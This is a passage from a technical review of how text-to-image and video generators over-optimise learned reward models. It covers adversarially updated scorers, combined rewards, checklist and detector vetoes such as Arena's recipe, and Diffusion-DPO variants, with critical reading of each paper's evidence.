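Like a KL penalty, the trigger cannot distinguish exploitation from improvement. If Stable Diffusion 3 became better than Qwen-Image at some prompts, its higher scores would set off retraining, which would teach the scorer to give the better images lower scores. According to the appendix, generated images outscored the references throughout training. If those scores came from the updated scorer, the trigger was active for almost the whole run and retraining never restored the intended order. If they came from the original PickScore, they show only that the original PickScore underrates Qwen-Image's pictures.

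The second version replaces PickScore with DINOv2, a vision network that learned its features from images without human labels. DINOv2 itself stays frozen, and a small network on top of it, called the head, learns to separate reference images from generated ones. The head scores one feature vector for the whole image and a random selection of vectors for small patches:

R = 0.7 · R_global + 0.3 · R_local

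R_local is the average score of the selected patches. The global score mainly reflects objects and composition, and the patch score reflects texture. For both kinds of vector, the head minimises a hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − h(reference)) + max(0, 1 + h(generated))

Here h is the head's output. The loss is zero once the reference scores at least 1 and the generated image at most −1, so the head does not keep widening the gap between them. The head takes ten training steps for each generator step.

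The DINO scorer never receives the prompt, yet training with it raised the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69 and text-rendering accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69. This is possibly because garbled letters and malformed objects look unlike anything in the reference images, so the scorer can penalise them without the prompt. It would probably penalise a well-drawn picture of the wrong animal much less.

### What the human judges preferred

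The win rates of 70.0% and 72.4%, which the paper's abstract gives in one sentence, come from two differently trained generators. The introduction describes the 70.0% as a result for aesthetics, while the results section gives it for image quality, which covers fidelity, coherent structure and freedom from artifacts. The table uses the results section's label.

| Adv-GRPO's scorer | Compared with | Adv-GRPO's win rate |
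|---|---|---|
| Updated PickScore | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | 70.0% for image quality |
| Updated PickScore | Untrained Stable Diffusion 3 | 72.6% for aesthetics |
| DINO head | Untrained Stable Diffusion 3 | 72.4% for aesthetics |
| DINO head | Flow-GRPO with fixed DINO similarity | 66.3% for image quality, 75.2% for aesthetics |
| DINO head | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | 93.5% for image quality |

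With an updated PickScore, the average score rose from 21.70 to 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 that Flow-GRPO reached with the fixed scorer, and judges still preferred the images. Updating therefore did more than slow the training down. A run with the fixed scorer and a KL penalty reached only 21.84. But updating only reduced the damage. Mao and colleagues found that training with the updated PickScore still tended to lower image quality compared with the untrained generator.

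The fourth row is the closest test of a learned scorer against a fixed one when both use DINO and reference images. Flow-GRPO's reward there was a fixed measure of each generated image's similarity to the references. The learned head clearly won, but it also used patch scores, which may account for some of its advantage.

The team also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 directly on the reference images. Judges preferred the DINO-trained version to this one more than 70% of the time for both aesthetics and image quality, so training with the reward did more than teach the model to copy the references. SRPO's experiment with real photographs lacked this control.

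Mao and colleagues also report an 85.3% win rate for aesthetics over Flow-GRPO, but this figure doesn't measure the effect of updating a scorer. It comes from training on text rendering, where the main reward is a fixed program that reads the letters. The only change they made to the rewards was to add one for similarity to the reference images.

The number of judgements behind each win rate is also unclear. The main text describes 12 experts comparing images for 100 prompts, which gives 1,200 judgements per comparison. The appendix describes 100 questions with three experts each, or 300 judgements. If those 300 covered all ten comparisons in the study, each comparison would have only 30. A 70% win rate would be strong evidence if it came from 1,200 judgements (840 wins), but fairly weak evidence if it came from 30 (21 wins).

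### CoRe: ten scorer updates for every generator update

The most detailed study of how adversarial updating fails is *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026), which trained Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The scorer is a small head attached to one of the generator's layers, and it rates the noisy intermediate states directly, without decoding each video. This saves compute, but it also makes it easier for the generator to learn to produce whatever the scorer overrates.

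With a fixed scorer and no restraint, the videos began to blur around step 15, developed grid-like artifacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. The team then added the ordinary diffusion training loss on real videos as a restraint, which slowed the damage, as the next table shows. Motion is the percentage of videos with substantial movement, and imaging quality is an automatic rating.

| Step | Score, real videos | Score, generated videos | Gap | Motion | Imaging quality |
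|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 0.115 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| 500 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 0.199 | 54.2 | 67.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 0.241 | 27.8 | 64.2 |

The fixed scorer rated generated videos further and further above real ones while the videos lost most of their movement.

CoRe, the team's method, gives the scorer 5 to 10 training steps for each generator step, always on newly generated samples. The scorer's loss is

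softplus(ℓ_gen − ℓ_good) + 0.5 · softplus(ℓ_poor − ℓ_good)

where ℓ is the raw score and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z). The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss for ranking a good real video above a generated one. The second ranks the good real video above a poor one, such as a real video with unstable motion.

The second term is needed because a video can look real without being good. A scorer trained only to separate real videos from generated ones can rely on technical traces that no viewer would notice, and the generator learns to hide those traces instead of making better videos. Training the scorer on poor real videos as well makes it learn some other standard.

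Three anchors restrain the generator:

- **A relative target.** The reward term is max(0, ℓ_real − ℓ_gen), which falls to zero once a generated video scores as high as a real one for the same prompt. This happened on 44% of generator steps.
- **The diffusion loss.** The generator keeps training on real videos in the ordinary way.
- **A feature match.** Another term pulls the generated video's internal features towards those of the matching real video.

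Updating the scorer without these anchors failed. In one run, motion rose from 68.1 to 89.7 by step 300, then fell to 19.4 by step 750. The generator had learned to make nearly static videos, which automatically score well on frame-to-frame consistency.

Under CoRe, the gap between the scores of generated and real videos stayed near zero. This is limited evidence of quality, because the relative target does not reward the generator for opening a gap. The scorer also gave both groups about 0.55, and a scorer that gave every video 0.55 would also show no gap.

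In the main results, CoRe averaged 84.05 on six automatic measures, compared with 81.38 for the untrained generator and 80.60 with a fixed scorer. Imaging quality still fell, from 67.9 to 64.4. The appendix is meant to list every run, but the two runs it includes with all the anchors at the same step average 81.0 and 81.4. These averages are about level with the untrained generator and don't match the main result.

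The test was also short. CoRe's step count includes 300 steps that trained only the scorer, so by step 600 the generator had received at most 300 updates. The run without anchors still had a motion score of 77.8 after 200 generator updates, and its collapse appeared only when it was measured after 550. CoRe would have to run for at least 550 generator updates to show that the anchors prevent a collapse rather than delay it. Su and colleagues report no human ratings.

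### Other adversarial scorers

*AdaGen* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator frozen and trains a small network to choose its sampling settings at each step, such as the strength of prompt guidance. Training can change much less this way, but fixed rewards still caused problems. Optimising FID, a statistical distance between sets of generated and real images, produced a good score of 2.56 but poor-looking pictures. Optimising ImageReward made the pictures converge on a similar style.

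Judging by the sample images, a discriminator that kept learning alongside the small network gave a better balance between quality and variety. Training became unstable when the number of sampling steps rose from 8 to 32. Ni and colleagues traced this to erratic jumps in the chosen settings and largely fixed it by smoothing those settings over time, so instability in adversarial training does not always come from the discriminator.

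*Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAN-RM, which updates the reward model between rounds of generator training. The reward model learns to distinguish 500 target images from the generator's output. It then rates ten new images for each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-rated become a preference pair for direct preference optimisation. The next round starts with a reward model retrained on the improved generator's images.

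Over three rounds, FID (lower is better) fell from 72.06 to 66.20, 64.98 and 63.61 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 62.83 to 61.95 for SDXL. The comparison set came from JourneyDB, which also supplied the target images, so the drop mainly shows that the generator moved towards its target. In a test with 14 volunteers and 50 prompts, the trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 won 74.4% of comparisons with the original.

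*RETOUCHIQ* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment that tests the assumption behind all these methods, that a scorer judges a generator better after training on the generator's current output. The researchers trained a language-model agent to retouch photographs in Adobe Lightroom. Their scorer first learned to rank people's real edits above artificially spoiled versions. It was then less reliable at ranking the agent's edits, which combined several adjustments, whereas the spoiled versions often changed only one. Alternating between training the agent and retraining the scorer on the agent's edits gave the highest accuracy on those edits and the best retouching scores. However, "accuracy" here means ranking the person's edit first, which is wrong whenever the agent's edit is better.

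### References also set the taste

An adversarial scorer can correct PickScore's aesthetic biases only by replacing some of them with those of the reference images, which come from Qwen-Image in Adv-GRPO. Mao and colleagues praise the images from their DINO-trained model for "richer color saturation" and more varied background detail, but other teams list strong saturation and needless detail among the signs of over-optimisation. If Qwen-Image's pictures are too colourful for a particular user, the scorer will still reward that level of colour.

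Changing the references can change the style. Mao and colleagues used collections of anime and science-fiction images to move Stable Diffusion 3 towards each look, though they show the results only in sample images. A developer who wants plain snapshots could presumably use snapshots as references, but would have to choose them carefully, since the scorer may pick up anything the references share. If all the snapshots came from one phone, training could reward that phone's sharpening and compression along with natural skin.

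Matching the references also limits how much the generator can improve. If its images matched them exactly, the scorer could no longer tell the two apart, even if people wanted something better. Copying Qwen-Image makes sense for an older model such as Stable Diffusion 3, but the developer of the best available generator has no stronger one to copy and would need real photographs or a selection of its own generator's best images.

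In theory, adversarial updating should protect variety. If the generator keeps making one picture, similar pictures become far more common in its output than among the references, and their score falls. But the generator can switch to another narrow set of images each time the scorer learns to mark down the last one. GANs often fail in this way, which is called mode collapse. Mao and colleagues did not measure how much images from the same prompt differ, so their results do not show whether Adv-GRPO avoids the problem. In the unanchored video runs, the generator settled on one dull kind of output even though the scorer was constantly updated.

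### Fewer labels, more choosing

The saving in new labels is large. GAN-RM's 500 unlabelled target images took the place of the roughly one million human choices behind Diffusion-DPO, the method Liu and colleagues used for comparison. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GAN-RM scored higher on ImageReward and PickScore and equalled Diffusion-DPO on HPS. On the stronger SDXL, Diffusion-DPO was better on all three:

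| Training of SDXL | ImageReward | PickScore | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.790 | 21.24 | 0.293 |
| Diffusion-DPO, about a million human choices | 1.033 | 21.63 | 0.301 |
| GAN-RM, 500 target images | 0.893 | 21.31 | 0.296 |

PickScore and Diffusion-DPO were trained on the same collection of human choices, which gives Diffusion-DPO an advantage on PickScore. The shared data is a weaker explanation for its lead on the other two scorers, so human choices still seem to contain information that 500 good pictures do not.

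Adv-GRPO may also need few reference images. With the DINO scorer, using 200 references raised the similarity score from 0.592 before training to 0.621, the same score as with the full set. But similarity to the references is the easiest thing for this method to improve, so the test does not show that 200 references are enough to produce images people like.

These methods still rely on human choices. The first version of Adv-GRPO depends on the ones used to train PickScore, and CoRe takes its good and poor videos from an existing preference dataset. GAN-RM and the DINO scorer need no preference labels, but somebody has to choose the target images, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that poor ones would weaken the scorer. A team that wants a new look can replace a few hundred pictures instead of commissioning a million comparisons, but it still has to retrain the generator.

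## Do combined rewards and explicit checks stop exploitation?

A developer can also train a generator against several scorers at once, so that an image that exploits one may score lower on another. Xue and colleagues tried this with DanceGRPO. They found that generators trained on HPSv2.1 alone tended to produce unnatural, "oily" images, and that adding CLIPScore, the rough measure of prompt match, kept the images more natural. They normalise each score separately before combining the two, as ParetoSlider does.

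The table gives their results for FLUX.1-dev.

| Reward | HPSv2.1 | CLIPScore | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

The combined run gained less on HPSv2.1, so its images may look more natural partly because training changed them less. But a milder version of the HPS run would presumably score between 0.561 and 0.659 on GenEval. The combined run scored 0.687, above the untrained generator, so CLIPScore must have done more than weaken the effect of the HPS reward. GenEval is not a fully independent check, however, because part of its scoring uses a CLIP model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the GenEval score was almost the same with CLIPScore (0.522) as without it (0.521). The evidence that the images look less oily is a set of samples, because the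 human raters compared images from before and after training, not from the two reward settings.

### When errors cancel

Suppose one scorer overrates an image by 0.4 for each unit of extra saturation and another underrates it by 0.4. Their average is correct at every level of saturation. If the second scorer underrates it by only 0.2, the average still overrates the image by 0.1 per unit, and training still leads to garish colours, only more slowly. Averaging also doesn't help when both scorers fail to penalise the same flaw, such as a sixth finger.

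More generally, suppose that k scorers have errors with the same variance σ² and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

Averaging four scorers with unrelated errors (ρ = 0) reduces the error variance to a quarter of σ². With ρ = 0.6 it falls only to 0.7σ², and adding more scorers cannot bring it below 0.6σ². A second scorer helps most when its errors are negatively correlated with the first scorer's. Adding another CLIP model trained on similar preferences may help little.

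Even a small average error can be a problem, because training pushes the model towards images with the largest combined error. For example, when Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, the images were still saturated, presumably because the detector does not penalise strong colour.

In tests on UniGenBench++, a benchmark for following prompts, Wang and colleagues found that a reward mix released with DiffusionNFT did worse than their own scorer, RationalRewards. The mix combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, all built on CLIP, and adds checks of object placement and lettering at some stages.

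| Generator | Overall, before → after | Requested style, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 → 60.1 | 85.0 → 76.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.7 → 62.6 | 89.8 → 77.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 → 75.6 | 94.7 → 83.8 |

All three generators became worse at producing the requested style, including the one whose overall score rose. The three preference and similarity scorers may all measure style poorly, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

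### Using doubt as a warning

An early method, TextNorm, tries to detect when a scorer is unsure. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, score each image against its own prompt and against similar prompts with a different meaning. For "two dogs", the alternatives might include "three dogs" and "three cats". The new reward is

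exp(r₀/τ) / (exp(r₀/τ) + exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_m/τ))

where r₀ is the score for the real prompt, r₁ to r_m are the scores for the alternatives, and τ controls how much small differences count. With one alternative and τ = 0.1, scores of 1.0 for "two dogs" and 0.9 for "three dogs" give a reward of 0.73. If the second score is 0.5, the reward is 0.99. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so the method removes any bonus that an image gets regardless of the prompt, much as SRPO's subtraction does.

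TextNorm then combines the normalised rewards from ImageReward and PickScore, either by averaging them or by also subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ · variance

If the two rewards are 0.9 and 0.5 and λ = 1, the result is 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66. If both scorers wrongly give an image 0.9, they agree, so there is no penalty.

Kim and colleagues tested the scorers on 27,500 images that people had labelled as matching or not matching their prompts. Given a random matching image and a random non-matching one, PickScore scored the matching image higher 76.4% of the time. Normalisation raised this to 78.0%. It rose to 82.2% when they combined two scorers, using the disagreement penalty for some prompts and a plain average for the rest. So the second scorer helped more than normalisation. With random alternative prompts, the figure fell to 64.1%.

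Kim and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 prompts and had people compare the results. After reinforcement learning, the generator trained on TextNorm produced images that matched their prompts much better than those from generators trained on ImageReward or PickScore, but image quality was lower. They suspect the quality was lower because they tuned TextNorm on labels that mainly concerned prompt match. Those labels also came from the same benchmark as the training prompts, which may have helped TextNorm.

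### Five million votes are not enough

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes the most complete attempt to combine rewards. The method comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where users vote between images from unnamed generators.

The first component is a Bradley–Terry preference model built on Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model. Arena trained it on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. Arena removed votes from careless users and added copies of the images with brightness, contrast and saturation changed by up to 5%. The altered copies should make the preference model less sensitive to small colour differences, but they offer little protection against the much larger shifts that a long training run can produce.

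Arena's researchers first trained FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, on this preference model alone and, in a separate run, on PickScore alone. To measure quality, they used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare each trained generator's images with the base model's for 1,000 prompts, where a 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good. The reward kept rising in both runs, but quality by this measure soon levelled off and then fell. The run on Arena's preference model peaked at 50.7%, and the PickScore run was below 50% from the first checkpoint tested.

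Prompt match suffered most. In both runs, the trained generator lost more than half of the comparisons on prompt match and kept getting worse, although with Arena's scorer its images looked at least as good as the base model's. A single preference score allows this trade-off because a more attractive picture can make up for a missing object.

These curves show over-optimisation in a strong recent generator, using a scorer based on a very large set of human votes. However, they depend on an AI judge, and a second judge, GPT-5.4, ranked the runs differently, scoring the Arena run at 41.7% and the PickScore run at 51.7%.

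### Checklists and their side effects

The second component is a checklist for each prompt. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 182,230 yes-or-no questions for 10,000 training prompts, or about 18 per prompt. The questions depend on one another. For a colouring page with tiny skulls, one question is whether there are any skulls, and a later one is whether they are tiny. If the answer to the first is no, the second counts as no too. Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions during training, and the reward is the share of yes answers.

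A generator can exploit this reward by making the requested things too obvious. One prompt was for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on votes and the checklist added a solid wooden horse on the table. Arena suggests that extra objects make the requested ideas easier for the judge to recognise but clutter the picture.

The third component therefore checks for things that should not be there, such as scenery behind a logo that was meant to have no background. When this check was applied to every prompt, the generator also removed harmless background detail and left flat white space. Background detail can be acceptable even if the prompt doesn't mention it, such as flowers in an Impressionist picture of a country road.

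Arena uses a gate, a rule that switches a reward on only for certain prompts. Another Gemini model sorted the prompts into 3,140 strict, 4,443 neutral and 2,405 open ones, and the check for unwanted content applies only to the strict ones. For example, "Cat in red moccasins" is open, while a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" is strict.

Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand to test the gate. Their labels matched the model's strict-or-not decision 89.5% of the time. Of the 120 prompts that the model classified as strict, they considered 20 not strict, so about one in six prompts that receive this reward probably shouldn't.

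### A veto that does not pay

Training on the votes, the checklist and the gated check improved the generator but did not end the exploits. The researchers examined 205 failures and found two recurring faults. The generator added garbled text, for example on a napkin in a scene that called for no writing. It also made photographs when asked for drawings, for example producing a realistic picture when the prompt asked for the style of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow.

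They wrote a detector for each fault. Like ArtifactReward, each detector is a question put to a vision-language model. The text detector applies to every prompt, while the style detector applies only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style. The style detector compares each image with the base model's image, presenting the pair in both orders.

A detected exploit does not subtract a fixed penalty. It cancels any positive preference reward:

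safeguarded reward = z − v · max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalised preference score, so zero is the average over the whole training batch. The variable v is 1 if a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 if not. Suppose a prompt asks for a cartoon and the generator produces four images.

| Image | z | v | Safeguarded reward | Relative to the group's average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: attractive, but too photographic | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 → 0.3 |
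| B: good cartoon | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 → 0.7 |
| C: weak cartoon | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 → −0.3 |
| D: weak and too photographic | −1.0 | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 → −0.7 |

For image A the calculation is 1.2 − 1 · 1.2 = 0. For image D it is −1.0 − 1 · 0 = −1.0, because it has no positive reward to cancel. With the veto, training favours image B most strongly instead of the photographic image A.

The last column matters because Arena trains with DiffusionNFT, which subtracts the group's average from each reward. The veto lowers that average from 0 to −0.3, so A is still slightly above it. If the other rewards were equal, training would reinforce A a little. In practice, A might also lose points on the checklist for ignoring the requested style.

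The veto also has no effect when z is negative. If a prompt is so difficult that all its images score below the batch average, a photographic image at −0.2 still scores higher than a proper cartoon at −0.8.

This design is meant to avoid creating a new target. If clean images earned a bonus, the generator could collect it by producing images that pass the detector, perhaps by leaving out all signs and labels. The veto doesn't change a clean image's own reward. The image's relative reward can still rise, as B's does, so the veto weakens the incentive to optimise for the detector but doesn't remove it.

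Arena normalises each of the three rewards and adds them with equal weights. It then combines two generators, one trained with the detectors and one without, by averaging the changes that training made to their parameters.

### Which parts helped?

The main comparisons use Arena's scorer and FLUX.2-dev. Each figure is the trained generator's win rate against the base model. The last column uses images generated from 791 prompts in a separate benchmark.

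| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 52.7% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% | 33.6% |
| Votes and checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% | 55.6% |
| The same, with the gated check | 64.2% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| The same, with detectors too | 63.5% | 56.7% | 56.3% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% | 60.1% |

Combining votes with the checklist gives the clearest gain. Training on either reward alone produced a generator about as good as the base model or worse, while training on both produced one that beat the base model under both judges. The two rewards have different errors, since votes favour attractive pictures that may omit things and the checklist favours complete pictures that may be dull.

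The gated check added 5.3 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, but only 0.4 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 0.7 on the separate prompts. The paper's text gives the first gain as 7.1 points, which does not match its table. Gemini models also wrote the checklists and sorted the prompts, so Gemini 3.5 Flash's scores may reflect standards similar to those used in training.

The detectors changed which comparisons the generator won but did not raise its overall win rate. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins with detectors and 3% without them, while prompt match accounted for 16% with detectors and 9% without. Both changes are in the intended direction, but the paper does not report how often garbled text or unwanted photorealism appeared with and without the detectors, which would measure their effect directly.

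The generators with and without detectors often failed on different prompts, which explains why averaging them helped. One clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts and the other on 234, but both lost on only 92 of the same prompts.

Arena also tested four of its design choices by replacing each with a simpler version. The figures are win rates according to Gemini.

| Simpler version → Arena's version | With Arena's scorer | With PickScore |
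|---|---|---|
| Check for unwanted content on all prompts → strict prompts only | 60.5% → 64.2% | 52.0% → 58.1% |
| Detectors on all prompts → relevant prompts only | 55.9% → 63.5% | 57.0% → 57.1% |
| Detectors pay for clean images → veto | 52.6% → 63.5% | 41.9% → 57.1% |
| Average two checkpoints of one run → two different runs | 64.4% → 66.0% | 56.1% → 62.6% |

The evidence is strongest for the veto. Rewarding clean images instead did worse by 10.9 and 15.2 points, and by 9.4 and 17.4 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The other results are less consistent. For example, limiting the detectors to relevant prompts made almost no difference with PickScore when Gemini was the judge. Each win rate has a margin of error of about ±2.5 points, and every configuration was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the smaller gaps.

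The number of votes mattered too. The version without detectors or averaging reached 53.7% with a preference model trained on about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. Most of the benefit came from the first 100,000 votes. The slow growth after that fits Aouad and colleagues' finding that more comparisons raise the attainable gain only gradually.

The recipe still relies on early stopping. Arena tested each run after 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 steps and kept the best checkpoint. In the run with detectors, the checkpoints at 60 and 90 steps scored highest, so scores fell after 90 steps even with every safeguard in place. The drop might be noise, but it is what one would expect if the generator had begun to exploit something the detectors missed.

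### Results on the leaderboard

The strongest evidence comes from human comparisons. Arena entered its trained generators in its own leaderboard, where users compared images from different generators without knowing which generator had made each one.

| Generator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 |

On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 69 points means winning about 60% of direct comparisons, and a lead of 20 points means winning about 53%. Taking both margins of error into account, the gain for FLUX.2-dev is roughly between 50 and 88 points, and the gain for Ideogram-4 is between 6 and 33. The detectors and the averaging together raised FLUX.2-dev's score from 1190.3 by only about 12 points, which is less than the margin of error.

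According to *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, the trained Ideogram-4 was the best open model on the leaderboard of 4 September 2026. Seedream-5.0-pro (1258) and Google's nano-banana-2 (1261) ranked higher.

Ideogram-4 also shows how much the recipe depends on the generator. Training on votes alone gave a win rate of only 26.6%, according to Gemini. Training also damaged the generator's lettering, one of its strengths, so Arena added a lettering reward to every Ideogram run. A vision-language model transcribes the text in the picture without seeing the prompt, and the training code compares the transcript with the requested words. With the gated check as well, the win rate reached 55.3%. The researchers saw no clear exploits in this generator and used no detectors, so the improvement from 1204 to 1224 doesn't show whether detectors work.

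### Someone has to write the next detector

A detector can reject images only for the fault it describes. Arena's two detectors would miss overly smooth skin, or twenty seeds that all produce the same face. The questions they use came from a person inspecting failed images after a full training run. The next run may produce other faults, and then someone has to inspect the failures again, write another question, decide which prompts it applies to and retrain. This is much less work than collecting new votes, but it is still a retuning cycle.

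The checklists' side effects suggest that the cycle may not end quickly. The checklist corrected missing objects but encouraged clutter. The check for unwanted content reduced clutter but emptied the backgrounds, which led to the gate. Each repair improved the pictures overall, as the win rates show, but also gave the generator a new rule to exploit.

The model that checks the rules can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested general-purpose vision-language models on a benchmark for judging generated images. Qwen3-VL-32B picked the same image as people 64.1% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 74.4% of the time. Arena used different models, and a question such as "Are there skulls in the image?" is easier than choosing the better picture, so its error rate may be much lower. But the Arena paper acknowledges that nobody compared the models' checklist answers with human answers.

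Judges can be useful as rewards. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev directly on Qwen3-VL-32B's ratings, its UniGenBench++ score rose from 61.0 to 66.5, while training on the mix of older scorers lowered it slightly. They also found that such a model can give clearly different scores to images of similar quality, which adds noise to training.

A consistent error would be worse than noise because the generator could learn to exploit it. In Arena's recipe, one model runs the checklist, the check for unwanted content and both detectors. If it fails to detect a certain kind of malformed hand, all four will miss it. The preference model comes from the same Qwen3.6-27B network and may share some weaknesses, although the votes should have corrected a few of them.

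### Trained and tested on the same voters

Arena trains its preference model on votes from the same leaderboard it uses to measure success. The training votes end on 7 June 2026, before the trained generators could have entered, so the test doesn't reuse old votes. But the voters and the training prompts both come from the same site's users, so a preference model fitted to those users should help a generator win their votes. If the voters are too fond of bright colours, for example, both the training and the test will reward bright colours.

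The company also runs the competition in which it reports ranking first among open models. Blind voting limits how much it could favour its own entries, but a test on another site with different voters would be more convincing.

The runs with PickScore partly answer this objection because PickScore was not trained on any of Arena's votes. When PickScore replaced Arena's scorer, the full recipe still beat the base model in 62.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 62.3% of those judged by GPT-5.4. The version trained on Arena's own votes won only 57.2% of the comparisons judged by GPT-5.4. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the checklists and the way the recipe combines rewards. Other teams should be able to test the recipe with their own voters, since Arena has said it will release 1,000 of the training prompts. A run on that subset with PickScore won 61.5% of comparisons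 judged by Gemini.

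## Can training do without an outside reward model?

Some methods use no separate reward model. They either train the generator directly on pairs of images that people have compared or calculate the reward from the generator's own predictions.

### Learning straight from preference pairs

Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced the best-known method of learning from pairs, Diffusion-DPO, in 2023. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a technique from language models. It starts from the formula given earlier for the ideal generator under a KL penalty, p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(R(x)/β). Solving the formula for R gives the reward for which a given generator would be ideal:

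R(x) = β · log(p(x) / p_ref(x)) + constant

The constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison between two images made from the same prompt. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves only the generator and a frozen reference copy of it. Training can then fit people's choices by adjusting the generator.

A diffusion model has no practical way to calculate the probability of a finished image, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead. The training code adds noise to both images in a pair, and the generator and the frozen copy each predict that noise. Let d be the generator's squared error minus the frozen copy's, so that a negative d means the generator has become better at denoising the image. Apart from a constant factor, the loss that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, derive is

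−log σ(−β · (d_w − d_l))

where w is the preferred image and l the rejected one.

Wallace and colleagues trained SDXL on more than 851,000 human choices. According to Lamba and colleagues, the trained model's images looked better and matched prompts better than those from the original SDXL, even when the original had an extra refinement network. A version trained on AI-generated labels did about as well.

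### A wider gap and worse pictures

The loss depends only on the difference between d_w and d_l. With β = 100, the loss is 0.13 when d_w = −0.01 and d_l = 0.01. It is also 0.13 when d_w = 0.03 and d_l = 0.05, even though the generator has become worse at denoising both images in that case, including the one people preferred.

Fu and colleagues saw this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gap between the two images widened as intended, but both errors rose, and the samples developed over-saturated colours and texture artifacts. In longer runs, PickScore and HPSv2 scores rose early, then levelled off or fell. So over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model, because the generator can keep improving on the training loss while its pictures get worse.

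Their remedy limits how strongly each update pushes the generator away from the rejected image. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two errors, a small training step of size η changes the preferred image's error by about

−η · (‖g_w‖² − λ · g_w · g_l)

where λ is the weight on the rejected image. With g_w = (1, 0), g_l = (2, 1) and the ordinary weight of 1, the error rises by η. With λ = 0.5 it stays the same. The method chooses λ at each step to prevent a rise, using an approximation that adds almost nothing to the training time.

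In ordinary DPO, a pair loses almost all its influence once the generator clearly separates the two images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, consider this too early for refining fine detail, so they keep a small weight on such pairs and let the reference model slowly follow the generator. They also extend DPO to flow-matching models by replacing errors in the predicted noise with errors in the predicted velocity. They report improvements on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The two proposals are compatible in principle, since Linear-DPO prolongs useful updates and the other prevents harmful ones. Without that safeguard, longer training could also prolong the damage that Fu and colleagues observed.

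### Old pairs teach old lessons

Most of this work uses the Pick-a-Pic v2 dataset. According to *FestDPO* (2026), the dataset contains 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, with images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL. Fu and colleagues' results show how much the value of such a dataset depends on the generator. In the table, "ordinary fine-tuning" means training the generator to imitate images from the dataset, without comparing them.

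| Generator | Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | 5.49 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 5.79 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 5.66 |
| | Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 5.87 |
| SDXL | None | 0.2290 | 0.2900 | 6.13 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.2228 | 0.2883 | 5.97 |
| | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2288 | 0.2927 | 6.14 |
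| | Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.2308 | 0.2938 | 6.13 |

Imitating the dataset improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than Diffusion-DPO did on all three scores, but made SDXL worse on all three. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports the same pattern and attributes it partly to the quality of the images in Pick-a-Pic, which are much better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's but worse than SDXL's.

Comparisons become outdated more slowly than examples, because even two mediocre images can show which colour scheme people prefer. Diffusion-DPO therefore still slightly improved SDXL's HPSv2 score, but SDXL's aesthetic score barely changed. A newer generator may also no longer make the mistakes that decided many of the old comparisons, and those comparisons don't include its new mistakes.

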